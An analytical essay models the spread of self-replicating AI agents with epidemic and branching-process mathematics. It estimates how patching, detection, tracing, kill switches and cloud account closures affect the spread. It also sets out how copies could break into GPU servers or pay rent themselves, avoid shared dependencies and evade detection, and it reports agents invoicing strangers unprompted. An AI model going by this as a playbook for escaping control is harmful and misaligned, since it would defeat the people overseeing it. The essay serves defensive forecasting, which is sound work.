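The 61% is higher than the 44% that Guan and colleagues report for the whole experiment and the 34% calculated from their counts of attempts, so the agent doesn't seem to have done worse because these flaws were new. But it didn't have to discover them. The researchers gave it public advisories while it was running, and for the two Linux flaws it also had a document containing published instructions for exploiting them. The test therefore measures how well the agent uses published information, not how well it would do with a flaw that nobody has explained in public. Three flaws are also too few to predict success on the next one.

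An *R* calculation should also allow for attempts that gain control but fail to start a copy, since the 61% measures only whether the worm gained control. In the main experiment, about 88% of the machines the worm controlled went on to run a copy.

Guan and colleagues argue that a worm with an updatable knowledge base could use new flaws within hours of disclosure. They didn't measure that delay, but they note that human attackers exploited the Marimo flaw within ten hours. Because the worm took days to spread through the Toronto network, owners who patched within a day or two could have protected many machines before it reached them. Most owners don't patch that quickly. In Qualys's data, 63% of cases were still unfixed after a week.

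### "You can't patch your way out of it"

Page's (2026) article about the Toronto worm is headlined *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the research, made a similar point. InternetUA's *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026) quotes him in Ukrainian as saying that protection would require a perfectly secure system, which isn't currently achievable.

Any single patch has a small effect. If owners completely eliminated one of the six yearly flaws in the example, the share of usable machines would drop only from 39% to 34%. The owner of one machine also can't rely on patching to protect it, because some flaws may not be closed in time. Stopping the spread is easier than protecting every machine, because *R* only has to fall below 1, which can happen while many machines are still vulnerable.

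Suppose a replicator spends a full attempt on every machine, so that *R* is proportional to the usable share, and that flaws now stay open for 30 days on average. Owners can stop the spread by cutting that average to 18 days if *R* is 1.5, about 8 days if it is 3, or 2.4 days if it is 10. Reaching 18 days seems feasible, since organisations had only 27% of cases still open on day 28 in 2024, compared with 35% in 2025. An average of 2.4 days is far below anything in these data and might be impossible for flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists.

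A stronger objection to relying on patches is that many weaknesses are bad settings or weak passwords, which a software update doesn't fix. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions in the cloud accounts of organisations' suppliers. If servers are similar and each gets one such weakness every two years, these weaknesses alone would leave 38% of machines open. Adding software flaws would raise the share to 62%. To bring an *R* of 1.5 down to 1, owners would then have to close software flaws in an average of 3.6 days instead of 18, or fix the passwords and settings faster too.

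Patching also does less to slow copies that can quickly check whether a machine is usable. The earlier replicator spends 10 seconds checking each machine and attacks only the usable ones. In a large company where every machine could host a copy, cutting the usable share from 39% to 22% would lower its *R* only from 65.6 to 65.3, because finding another target takes almost no time. But if only one internet address in 10,000 led to a machine that could host a copy, the same cut would lower *R* from 1.09 to 0.62. Patching is most likely to stop the spread when suitable machines are already rare, as GPU servers are on the open internet.

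I think the headline is too pessimistic about replicators only slightly above the threshold, but roughly right for those with an *R* of 10 or more.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

Defenders can use AI as well. Halstead and Righetti note that AI systems can now find real software flaws, and that they became much better at exploiting them in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The evidence on repair is more mixed. In the CyberGym-E2E tests, Claude Opus 4.5 usually repaired a flaw when given a demonstration of it, but rarely repaired the intended flaw when it had to start from scratch.

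Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make machines safer, because the share with an open flaw depends on *ν*/*μ*. If AI doubles the number of flaws that become public and halves the time each stays open, that share stays the same. It helps more if developers find flaws before they release the software, because those flaws never reach anyone's machine. At present, people seem to be finding flaws faster than they can fix them. CIS describes a backlog of reports so large that some programmes that pay people to report flaws have closed, while the speed of repair has stagnated.

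Writing the patch is also only part of the delay. If developers take 7 days to write a patch and owners take 23 to install it, an AI that writes patches instantly reduces the total delay from 30 days to 23, and the share of usable machines from 39% to 31%. Guan and colleagues recommend automating the checks that a patch works, which would speed up installation. They also suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws in an organisation's machines.

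Defenders could also get access to a powerful model before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about a four-month head start before the release of an open-weight model. The median respondent in each group thought it would reduce the risk from worms, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

On the 2025 patching curve, about 10% of cases would still be open four months after a patch came out. If attackers could use only the flaws that defenders had found and patched at the start of that period, an *R* of 5 would fall to about 0.5. But defenders would find some flaws near the end of the four months, leaving owners little time to patch. Attackers could also keep using the released model to look for new flaws.

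## Detection and removal

Patching protects machines that don't host a copy yet. Copies already running stop only when somebody finds and removes them, their machine fails, or something they depend on disappears. Defenders can stop these copies in several ways, and each changes a different part of the model.

| What defenders do | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Find and remove one copy | Shortens the average life of a copy, which lowers *R* |
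| Use one discovery to find related copies | Ends a group of copies together, so their lives are no longer independent |
| Cut off something that every copy needs | Leaves *R* unchanged until the cut, then ends the spread everywhere |

### A deadline for each copy

If defenders discover and remove each copy at a rate of *δ* per day, and other causes, such as shutdowns and hardware failures, remove it at a rate of *γ* per day, a copy lasts 1/(*γ* + *δ*) days on average. For example, if a copy would last 30 days on average without detection, and defenders would take 10 days on average to discover and remove it, it lasts 7.5 days on average, and *R* is a quarter of what it would be without detection.

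*R* is 1 when the average life of a copy equals the average time it needs to produce one new copy. To keep *R* below 1, defenders effectively have to remove copies in less than that time, on average.

| Replicator | Average time to produce one new copy |
|---|---|
| Code Red, at 10 scans a second | 20 minutes |
| Copies as good as Opus 4.6, at 81% | 56 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, at 19% | 4 hours |
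| The worm in the 33-machine experiment | 4 days |

The two middle rows assume 45 minutes per attempt. All the AI figures assume that every target is usable, so the deadlines would be longer where usable machines are rare. People can't clean thousands of machines within 56 minutes of each infection, but four days might be enough for a well-run company that knew what to look for.

### How many copies exist at the first discovery

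Before the first discovery, nobody is looking for other copies. Together, *n* active copies produce new ones at rate *rn* and are discovered at rate *δn*. The probability that the next event is a discovery is therefore *δ*/(*r* + *δ*), whatever the value of *n*. The number of new copies before the first discovery has a geometric distribution with an average of *r*/*δ*.

This derivation ignores other removals, but they have little effect on the average if *r* is the net growth rate and well above *δ*. *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (Trapman and Bootsma, 2008) proves that the distribution is still geometric if infected individuals stay infectious for varying lengths of time.

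The table assumes that discovering any one copy takes 10 days on average.

| Doubling time | Average number of extra copies at first discovery | Exceeded in about 1 outbreak in 20 | Average time to first discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3.5 | 12 | 4.3 days |
| 3 hours | 55 | 168 | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 166 | 500 | 7.4 hours |

Rapid copying gives defenders many chances to notice something, so the first discovery comes much sooner than the median detection time of 10 days. If copies doubled every hour, somebody would probably find one on the first day. Air and colleagues therefore make detection look slower than it would be when they contrast the 10-day median with copies made in 30 to 60 minutes, which they argue would outpace manual incident response.

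Acting on the discovery is harder. If defenders needed ten more hours to respond to the fastest outbreak in the table, it would grow from 167 copies to about 170,000, provided it didn't run out of targets. The slowest outbreak would grow by only 16% in the same time.

Copies that spread slowly can still be numerous when somebody first finds one. If copies on neglected household devices double every three days, and owners take a year on average to notice one, there would be about 84 extra copies at the first discovery, half as many as in the hourly case.

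These counts are also weak evidence about a replicator. Trapman and Bootsma point out that investigators can estimate only one parameter from the number of active cases at first detection, so they can't tell fast spread from slow discovery. *Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016) considers hospital outbreaks in which staff test everybody after the first case, and compares the information in patients' entry dates and lengths of stay with that in the case count alone. Dates add information, so investigators of an AI outbreak should record each copy's start time before they wipe the machines.

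*The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) assumes that each infection has a fixed probability of leading to detection. The same assumption suits an alarm triggered by a copy's arrival. If each installation has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering an alarm that somebody acts on, the first detected copy is the 20th on average, whether the copies double every hour or every month. Faster replication therefore gives no advantage until the alarm sounds, which makes weight transfers particularly useful to monitor.

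### Why a median dwell time is a poor estimate of *δ*

Security firms publish dwell times, which measure how long intruders are inside an organisation before they are detected. The 10-day figure that Air and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 report. The newest edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), gives a median of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The security company Sophos found a median of three days, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), which attributes a decline in dwell time partly to faster attackers and partly to faster defenders.

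As with patching, a forecast needs the average dwell time, which is longer than the median. If discovery is equally likely every day, a median of 14 days means an average of 20, so *δ* is 0.05 per day and the numbers of extra copies in the table double. Real dwell times vary much more than this assumption implies. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days for espionage and an average of 393 days for intrusions involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM.

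When dwell times vary this much, the right figure to use depends on the calculation. Suppose half of all copies land on machines where discovery takes 2 days on average and half on machines where it takes 200. The median dwell time is then about 7 days and the mean is 101. In a fast-growing outbreak, nearly all the copies are young and the closely watched machines produce most of the early discoveries, so the first discovery comes about as soon as if every copy took 4 days to find. *R* depends on the 101-day mean, because the copies that go undiscovered longest have the most time to reproduce.

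Dwell times also describe whole intrusions, each of which may involve many machines. If an intruder controls 30 machines and the organisation notices after 14 days, the discovery rate per machine is about a thirtieth of the rate per intrusion. A forecast that applies the 14-day figure to each copy separately would therefore predict discovery much too early.

Attackers told the victim about the intrusion themselves in 14% of Mandiant's cases, and in 44% of those involving ransomware, where they have to make contact to demand payment. An AI copy has no such reason to reveal itself. Mandiant's sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody found, and few organisations would hire investigators for a forgotten server.

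Together these problems probably make the published medians too short for copies on neglected machines. The medians could be too long for copies on busy GPU servers, where someone might notice a copy within hours. Dwell time ends at detection, so a forecaster also has to add the time needed for removal.

### Signals from a running copy

Air and colleagues list several signs defenders could look for, including large file transfers (about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B), unusual GPU use, newly started model servers and network scanning. A copy working on an attack also keeps expensive processors busy, which could draw the attention of anyone waiting to use them.

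They add that these signs might not be enough. The transfers and installations varied from run to run, so defenders couldn't rely on one fixed pattern, and companies that work with AI also move large models and run model servers every day.

How much this matters depends on what is normal for the network. Suppose a check flags 90% of copies but also flags 5% of legitimate large transfers. An AI company with 1,000 such transfers a day would have 50 false alarms a day, and its staff might soon stop investigating them. An engineering firm with 10 a month would have one false alarm every two months and could investigate every one. Machines with suitable GPUs are probably more common in the first kind of company, so the argument is somewhat convincing, but it is much less so for an ordinary office, where any new model server would be unusual.

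Neither of the main experiments gives a direct estimate of *δ*, because Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have made their worm harder to detect. Adding ordinary monitoring to such a test, and timing how long the staff took to notice, would provide a first direct estimate.

### Following one copy to others

A discovery can lead investigators to other copies, much as a diagnosis can lead to a patient's contacts. Zhang and Favero (2025), in *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups*, model a disease in which people catch an infection at gatherings. When doctors diagnose somebody, they trace each person infected at the same gathering with probability *p*. If *i* members of the group are still infectious, each one's removal rate is

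*γ* + *δ* + (*i* − 1)*δp*

The last term makes the lives of a group's members depend on one another, so the usual branching process, which assumes independence, no longer applies. Zhang and Favero restore independence by treating each group as one individual that produces further groups. They show that the resulting reproduction number has the same threshold as the reproduction number for individuals.

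For AI copies, a group could be ten copies in one company. Suppose each copy runs until it is discovered, which takes 10 days on average, and the company searches its other machines immediately after each discovery.

| Chance of finding each remaining copy in a search | Average life of a copy | *R* at one new copy every 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 days | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 days | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 days | 0.4 |
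| 100% | 1 day | 0.25 |

The last column gives *R* if new copies also arrive in groups of ten. *R* falls below 1 even if each search misses half the remaining copies, because each later discovery starts another search. Searching is less effective against single copies in separate households, because finding one reveals nothing about the others unless its records show where it came from or went.

Kutscher warns that organisations that delete logs after the standard 90 days can't establish how a much older intrusion began or how far it extended.

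### Filters across the internet

Network operators can slow a worm without finding and cleaning each machine. In their 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways to do this against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 scans a second. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering blocks traffic that matches the worm, so one update protects against every copy.

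If everybody took part, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection to give 95% certainty that the worm would reach no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in a day. Content filtering had to act within two hours of the first infection to meet the same target.

The 20 minutes is roughly how long a machine making 10 scans a second takes to make 11,930 scans, the limit at which Code Red's *R* is 1. A 30-minute reaction gives an *R* of 1.5, at which the worm would reach 58% of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they write that any reaction slower than 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect all of them.

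Defenders have less time to stop a faster worm. To keep the worm to 10% of machines, content filtering had to begin within 18 minutes if it made 100 scans a second, and within two minutes if it made 1,000.

Filters also have to cover almost all of the internet. With a two-hour reaction time, content filters at 75% of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm reach over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it to under 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But even instant filtering at the top 100 providers let the worm that made 100 scans a second reach at least 18% of vulnerable machines.

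Moore and colleagues blame the 0.3% of paths that the top 100 providers didn't cover. That figure is for paths between networks, but in their table the providers missed 1.1% of paths between vulnerable machines. If the uncovered paths were spread evenly, filtering would lengthen the faster worm's doubling time from about a minute and a half to over two hours. Infections would still grow because the simulation doesn't include cleaning infected machines.

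AI copies would probably be harder to filter by content because an agent devises a new attack for each target. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering works no better than blacklisting when no two copies look alike. Defenders would then have to act against each machine separately, but they would have hours or days to do so if copies spread as slowly as those in the Toronto experiment.

### WannaCry's switch and Conficker's long decline

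WannaCry stopped because its copies shared a weakness. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. A security researcher noticed the address and registered it, which halted the attack after seven hours without anyone having to visit the remaining vulnerable machines. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage, and that a worst-case version of it or NotPetya could have done about $100 billion.

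In a branching process, an event that ends every line at once is a terminal disaster. If it has a constant 1% chance of happening each day, it will eventually happen, but the average wait is 100 days. A replicator that doubles every two days reaches a million copies in 40 days, with a 67% chance that the disaster hasn't happened by then. So a shared dependency can guarantee that the spread eventually ends but do little to limit how far it gets. *Markov branching processes with disasters* (2018) also covers disaster rates that change over time. Extinction is then certain only if the rate, added up over all future time, is infinite. If the chance of a disaster fades quickly enough, perhaps because defenders lose interest, some lines may never be hit.

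Conficker's copies also shared a dependency, the web addresses they contacted for instructions. Defenders took over these addresses and had largely separated the worm from its operators by early 2009. But the copies didn't need instructions to spread, and according to *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, the number of infected machines kept rising in most countries until around the end of 2010.

After that, removal depended on the owners of millions of separate machines. Across 62 countries, the number of infected machines typically fell by 37% a year. At that rate, going from a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years. The number fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest.

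Countries where governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines did no better at removing the Conficker worm than other countries. Some providers may have decided that a worm no one was operating wasn't worth the cost of removing, but the infected machines were still open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses linked to GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data, or 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison. Providers might also leave AI copies in place if they did no obvious damage.

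The pattern an AI outbreak would follow depends on what its copies need to reproduce. If they all use one company's model, that company can stop them. Some agents in Palisade's tests downloaded the open weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Removing the model from that site would block further copies of this kind, but it wouldn't affect copies that already had the weights. In most successful runs, the agent transferred the weights directly.

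In the 15 main runs of the worm built by Guan and colleagues, shutting down the shared pool of models would have stopped every copy. They say that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it. That may be true of the design, in which copies install models on captured GPU servers.

### When cleaned machines catch it again

The earlier estimates of reach assumed that a cleaned machine can't host another copy. If whoever cleans it leaves the flaw open or the password unchanged, it returns to the supply of usable machines. With equally susceptible machines and an *R* above 1, the share that host a copy at any moment then settles at

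1 − 1/*R*

Suppose a company has 1,000 usable machines, copies last 10 days on average, and *R* is 2. If cleaning a machine also protects it from reinfection, the outbreak reaches about 800 machines and ends. If it doesn't, about 500 machines host a copy at any time, and staff clean 50 a day without reducing that number. To end the outbreak, they would have to remove copies in under five days on average, or protect machines as they clean them.

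The Conficker worm reinfected some cleaned machines after a restart. Organisations reported this to the Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, which wrote a "vaccination" tool to prevent reinfection.

Reinfection also makes clean-up data hard to interpret. A decline of 37% a year is equally consistent with infections that last about two years and never spread further, and with infections that last three months on average and each lead to 0.88 new ones. Only faster cleaning would help in the first case, while a modest effort to prevent reinfection would speed up the decline considerably in the second.

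Mozi, a worm that infects routers and other small devices, survived a kill switch. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced the worm with a harmless program. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still reports about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, similar to the 10,000 to 20,000 that researchers reported in 2019. The worm had no new ways of infecting devices, and the three researchers suggest that owners weren't patching or that new vulnerable devices kept coming online.

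When a population is stable, each infection leads to about one other (*R* ≈ 1). Mozi infections lasted 49 hours on average, but the median was only 10 hours, because a few devices stayed infected for months. If we had only the median and assumed a constant removal rate, we would estimate an average of 15 hours and an *R* of 0.3, and would wrongly expect the worm to disappear.

### Crackdowns that hit many copies together

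Defenders sometimes remove many but not all copies in a short time, for example when security software starts detecting the worm. The removals are then not independent, and the average *R* can be badly misleading.

Mathematicians call this a branching process in a random environment. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, which set that generation's *R*. Because each generation multiplies the number of copies left by the previous one, long-run growth depends on the average of log *R*. As *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* (2005) explains, the process is supercritical if that average is above zero, critical if it is zero and subcritical if it is below. Apart from trivial cases, only a supercritical process can survive indefinitely, and it may still die out early by chance.

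For example, suppose that *R* is 2 in a quiet generation and 0.2 in a crackdown, and that each is equally likely. The average *R* is 1.1, which looks like growth. But the average of log *R* is

(ln 2 + ln 0.2)/2 = (0.69 − 1.61)/2 = −0.46

so the number of copies typically shrinks by 37% per generation, and the line is certain to die out. After 20 generations the average is still 6.7 copies for each one at the start, because a few very lucky runs with hardly any crackdowns produce enormous numbers. In a run with ten quiet generations and ten crackdowns, the expected number is about 0.0001. If the same removals struck copies independently, with an *R* of 1.1 throughout and Poisson offspring, a single copy's line would have an 18% chance of surviving.

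With these values, the average of log *R* drops below zero once crackdowns occur in more than 30% of generations, even though the average *R* is then still about 1.46. The same rule applies if quiet periods and crackdowns tend to last for several generations, but the average then weights each state by its long-run share of generations. *The survival probability of critical and subcritical branching processes in finite state* (2017) studies this case.

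If each clean-up removes 90% of copies at random, the survivors need 3.3 doublings to return to their previous number. To keep the number of copies from growing over time, defenders therefore have to repeat the clean-up on average at least every 6.6 days if copies double every two days, or every 3.3 hours if they double every hour.

This holds only if the crackdown reaches every copy in the same period. If copies can move between many networks whose defenders act at different times, those in networks with no crackdown under way can replace the ones lost elsewhere. The population then grows at a rate closer to the average *R* of 1.1 and may survive. Defenders who share what they find and act together could therefore end an outbreak that would survive the same number of removals made at different times.

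## Copies that rent computers

A worm can only spread to machines it can break into. An AI agent with money could also rent a machine from a cloud company, start a copy there and let the copy earn its own rent. Patching doesn't stop this kind of spread, but each copy has to earn more than it costs to run.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, uses the term "rogue replication" for the wider threat of AI systems that can get and keep the resources they need to run without humans, and avoid shutdown. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) considers both buying and stealing computing power, and rates stealing as at least as viable as buying.

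### A reproduction number in dollars

For copies that pay their way, *R* is the net income a copy earns before shutdown, divided by the cost of starting another copy:

*R* = (*i* − *c*) × *L* / *K*

Here *i* is income per day, *c* is running cost per day, *L* is the average number of days a copy earns before somebody shuts it down, and *K* is the cost of starting another copy. The formula assumes that copies spend all their savings on new copies.

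*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host. At the third, it starts further copies, and at the fourth, it also adapts its own methods and code to changing conditions. An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers its costs, including those of failed attempts. But a copy that only breaks even has an *R* of zero, because it never saves money to start another copy.

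Their third level requires new copies to start faster than defenders shut copies down. A copy can pay for (*i* − *c*)/*K* new copies a day and faces a shutdown rate of 1/*L*, so this condition is equivalent to *R* > 1.

### The rent on two H100s

Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, so a copy needs two H100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips that usually have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median price of $3.92 an hour per chip for November 2026, which makes the rent about $188 a day. Suppose a new copy needs a week to set itself up and find customers, and then earns for 30 days on average before a provider closes its account. Starting a copy then costs a week's rent, or $1,317. (The week and the 30 days are invented.)

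| Income per day | *R* if savings survive a shutdown | *R* if savings are lost |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| $232 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $250 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| $300 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The last column applies if each copy keeps its own savings and loses them when its account closes. A copy whose account closes before it has saved $1,317 leaves no successor. If the risk of closure is the same every day, the chance of lasting long enough to pay for *j* successors is e^(−*j*/*R*), where *R* is the value from the formula. Adding up these chances gives an average of 1/(e^(1/*R*) − 1) successors. The spread can sustain itself only if this average is above 1, which requires *R* to be above 1.44. Copies could avoid losing their savings by sharing one wallet, which Qu and colleagues discuss, but whoever controls that wallet could then cut off all of them.

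When income is only slightly above the rent, small changes in price have a large effect on *R*. At $250 a day, with savings preserved, *R* falls from 1.4 to 1 if rents rise by 8%, or if providers close accounts after an average of 21 days instead of 30. But SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82 an hour, and at that price *R* would be 3.6, though the index also draws on contract prices.

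Copies that rent computers would multiply much more slowly than copies that break into them. Even with shared savings, their number would double about every 67 days at $250 a day and every three weeks at $300, compared with every 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator.

### When copies compete for the same income

Income per copy will probably fall as copies multiply, because they offer the same services to the same customers. Growth stops when the average copy earns *c* + *K*/*L*, which is its running cost plus its share of the cost of replacing copies that are shut down. In the example this is $232 a day. Dividing the total income available from a source by that figure gives the largest population the source could support.

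| Source of income | Total per day | Copies on two H100s | Copies on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI agent services, at list prices | $2,500 | 11 | 176 |
| All ransoms paid to cybercriminals in 2024 | $2.2 million | 9,600 | Over 150,000 |

The first row uses AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money*, which valued 30 days' use of 96,056 services at $74,931, or 78 cents per service. That value is the number of calls multiplied by published prices, so actual receipts may differ. The second row uses the $813 million figure for worldwide ransom payments cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The last column assumes a model small enough to fit on a gaming chip, which rents for $0.48 an hour.

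Both rows are generous estimates, since the copies would have to take every dollar from everyone who earns it now. But neither is an upper limit on the total population, because copies could also do other work, and the market for human freelance work is far larger than the market for agent services.

Chip supply is another limit. SemiAnalysis lists H100s as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026, and Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings in early November. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* mentions a marketplace that sells computing directly to software agents, but that marketplace has only hundreds of H100s, enough for a few hundred copies at most if each uses two.

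Running a larger model would take far more income. The same report forecasts that the first model suited to sustained, independent cyber operations will need tens to hundreds of H100s, and renting a hundred would cost about $9,400 a day. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. This would raise *R* if income stayed the same, but competitors could run the same models just as cheaply, so the price of the work would probably fall too.

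### Can agents earn the rent?

In the most direct test, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven frontier models a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as it could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The agents earned nothing except $5 that one paid itself. They used about $2,800 of computing, or $133 per agent per day, and spent another $360 on goods and services.

Two agents reached their email sending limits and began invoicing strangers for work nobody had ordered. Recipients complained about the spam, and the researchers stopped both runs. Aggressive selling could therefore lower *R* both by costing money and by getting a copy shut down sooner. However, three days is very little time to start a business, and almost every agent paused itself for most of that time.

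Freelance work looks more promising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent does a real freelance project at least as well as the professional did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched less than a year earlier.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an average project price of $632.60 and a median of $200. If a project's price doesn't affect the chance of success, Fable 5 would earn about $100 per attempt, on a computing budget of up to $150. Claude Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 8.3%, would earn about $53 on a budget of up to $50. Most projects stayed under these budgets, so both models might be close to breaking even.

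This calculation assumes that the agent has already won the job. The index also leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client. A freelancer whose clients rejected more than 80% of their work would soon struggle to find new jobs. Copies that run on rented machines would have to use open-weight models, since Anthropic controls access to Claude. An open-weight model that succeeded 5% of the time would earn about $32 per attempt, so it would need to attempt more than seven projects a day to earn $232.

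A few agents have made more money. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. A copy that could earn that much, about $29 a day, on one RTX 4090 would have an *R* of about 6. An experimental chatbot called Truth Terminal received a $50,000 donation from the investor Marc Andreessen, enough to start 38 copies in the H100 example. We hear about these cases because they made money, so they are poor evidence about the average copy. A second chatbot that did the same thing as Truth Terminal would probably get much less.

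Anthropic has tested an AI shopkeeper in its own office. The first version lost money over time, partly because staff talked it into selling goods at a loss. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. This growth is a sign of progress, but it doesn't show that the shops make a profit, and a company set them up for the AI.

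### Accounts and identity checks

Agents seem better at using accounts than at opening them. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and renting suitable machines, but every model failed the simulated identity check. AISI expected models to do substantially better on that check in future, because better image generators came out after the tests. AISI's later scores come from simplified tasks and don't establish that an agent could open a real account.

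Bottleneck Labs' agents didn't have to open their own bank, payment and email accounts, because the researchers supplied them. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* points out that banks must verify a legal person before opening an account, and an AI agent isn't one. It also describes North Korean workers who used AI to get and do remote jobs at more than 320 companies. They still needed people in the United States to host their laptops. Cryptocurrency wallets don't require a legal identity, but as long as most computing is sold only through accounts that require identity checks, a replicator probably needs a human helper or a way past the checks.

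Accounts may matter more to a forecast than machines. If one account can hold ten copies, the replicator has to pass only one check for every ten copies, but closing that account removes all ten. If a human helper opens five accounts and then stops, that also limits the number of copies, however much income they earn.

### METR's forecast to April 2026

METR considered the whole problem of replicating by renting computers when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert that long. Its aggressive projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that agents with horizons in this range were very unlikely to be able to replicate this way, because they would have to keep their resources while police and fraud investigators looked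 for them, and because agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

The forecast assumed that existing trends would continue, and the period it covered is over. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more worrying about a related risk. It concludes that agents working inside AI developers could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. Such agents could use their developer's computers without having to earn rent, so this finding doesn't show whether copies outside could support themselves.

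### Adding the two routes

A copy that can both break into machines and rent them produces successors by both routes, so its *R* is the sum of the average number of successors from each. If each route has an *R* of 0.6, neither can sustain the spread alone, but together they give an *R* of 1.2. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a line started by one copy has a 31% chance of never dying out. A forecaster who tested each route separately and found both below 1 would wrongly conclude that the copies were certain to die out.

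The sum is correct only if every copy can use both routes fully.

| How copies use the routes | Combined *R* |
|---|---|
| Every copy uses both fully | 1.2 |
| Every copy gives half its time to each | 0.6 at most |
| Each copy uses only the route that created it | 0.6 |

Time may not be a serious constraint if copies spend much of it waiting for customers or file transfers. If it is a serious constraint, copies that rent computers lose the most by splitting their time between paid work and other tasks, because a copy that works half as many hours still pays the full rent.

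Copies on stolen machines can also fund rented ones, because they pay no rent and can save everything they earn. A copy that earns $100 a day loses money on two rented H100s, but on a stolen server it could save enough to pay for a rented copy in about two weeks. An estimate of *R* for renting that assumes every copy pays rent would leave out this funding.

Copies that spread by both a fast route and a slow one can still multiply slowly. Suppose successors take one day to appear by break-in and 30 days by renting, with an *R* of 0.6 for each route. The Euler–Lotka equation gives a doubling time of 54 days, compared with about 4 days if both routes took one day. Break-ins alone can't replace the copies that are lost, so growth depends on the slower rented copies.

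Defenders can bring the total below 1 by reducing just one of the two routes from 0.6 to below 0.4. Cloud companies could reduce the rental route that much by closing accounts a little over a third sooner, if copies' net income and start-up costs stay the same.

Both routes may also depend on the same companies, since much of the computing worth stealing belongs to cloud providers that also rent it out. Suppose each route has an *R* of 1 in generations without a crackdown and 0.2 in generations with one, and the two kinds of generation are equally likely, so each route still averages 0.6. If crackdowns hit the routes independently, the number of copies typically grows by about 4% per generation. If the same provider's crackdowns hit both routes at once, the combined *R* is either 2 or 0.4 in each generation, and the number of copies typically shrinks by 11% per generation until they die out.

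## Combining uncertain factors into a forecast

A forecast of spread is the product of several factors, most of which are uncertain by at least tenfold. Multiplying only the best guess for each factor can give a badly wrong answer, even if every guess is reasonable.

### When the best guess for *R* is 0.1

Suppose that the median estimate of *R* is 0.1, with a 90% range from 0.001 to 10. An outbreak with *R* at the median would die out almost immediately, but the range includes values well above 1. We can calculate the chance that *R* exceeds 1 if we assume that it follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In powers of ten, the median is −1 and the 90% range runs from −3 to 1, so the standard deviation is 2/1.645 = 1.22. *R* exceeds 1 when the power exceeds 0, which is 0.82 standard deviations above the median, so the chance is about 21%.

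Using the average instead would be no better. A few very large values pull the average of this distribution up to 5, so a forecaster who used it would predict rapid growth despite a 79% chance that such growth is impossible. Even an *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee growth. With the geometric offspring distribution, a single copy's line then survives with probability 1 − 1/*R*. Averaging the survival probability over the whole distribution of *R* gives a 13% chance of takeoff, meaning that the line escapes early extinction.

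*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives a more extreme example, about the number of civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies nine uncertain factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. Using only the best guesses makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible. This probability is too low by more than 42 orders of magnitude, because several factors could easily be low at once.

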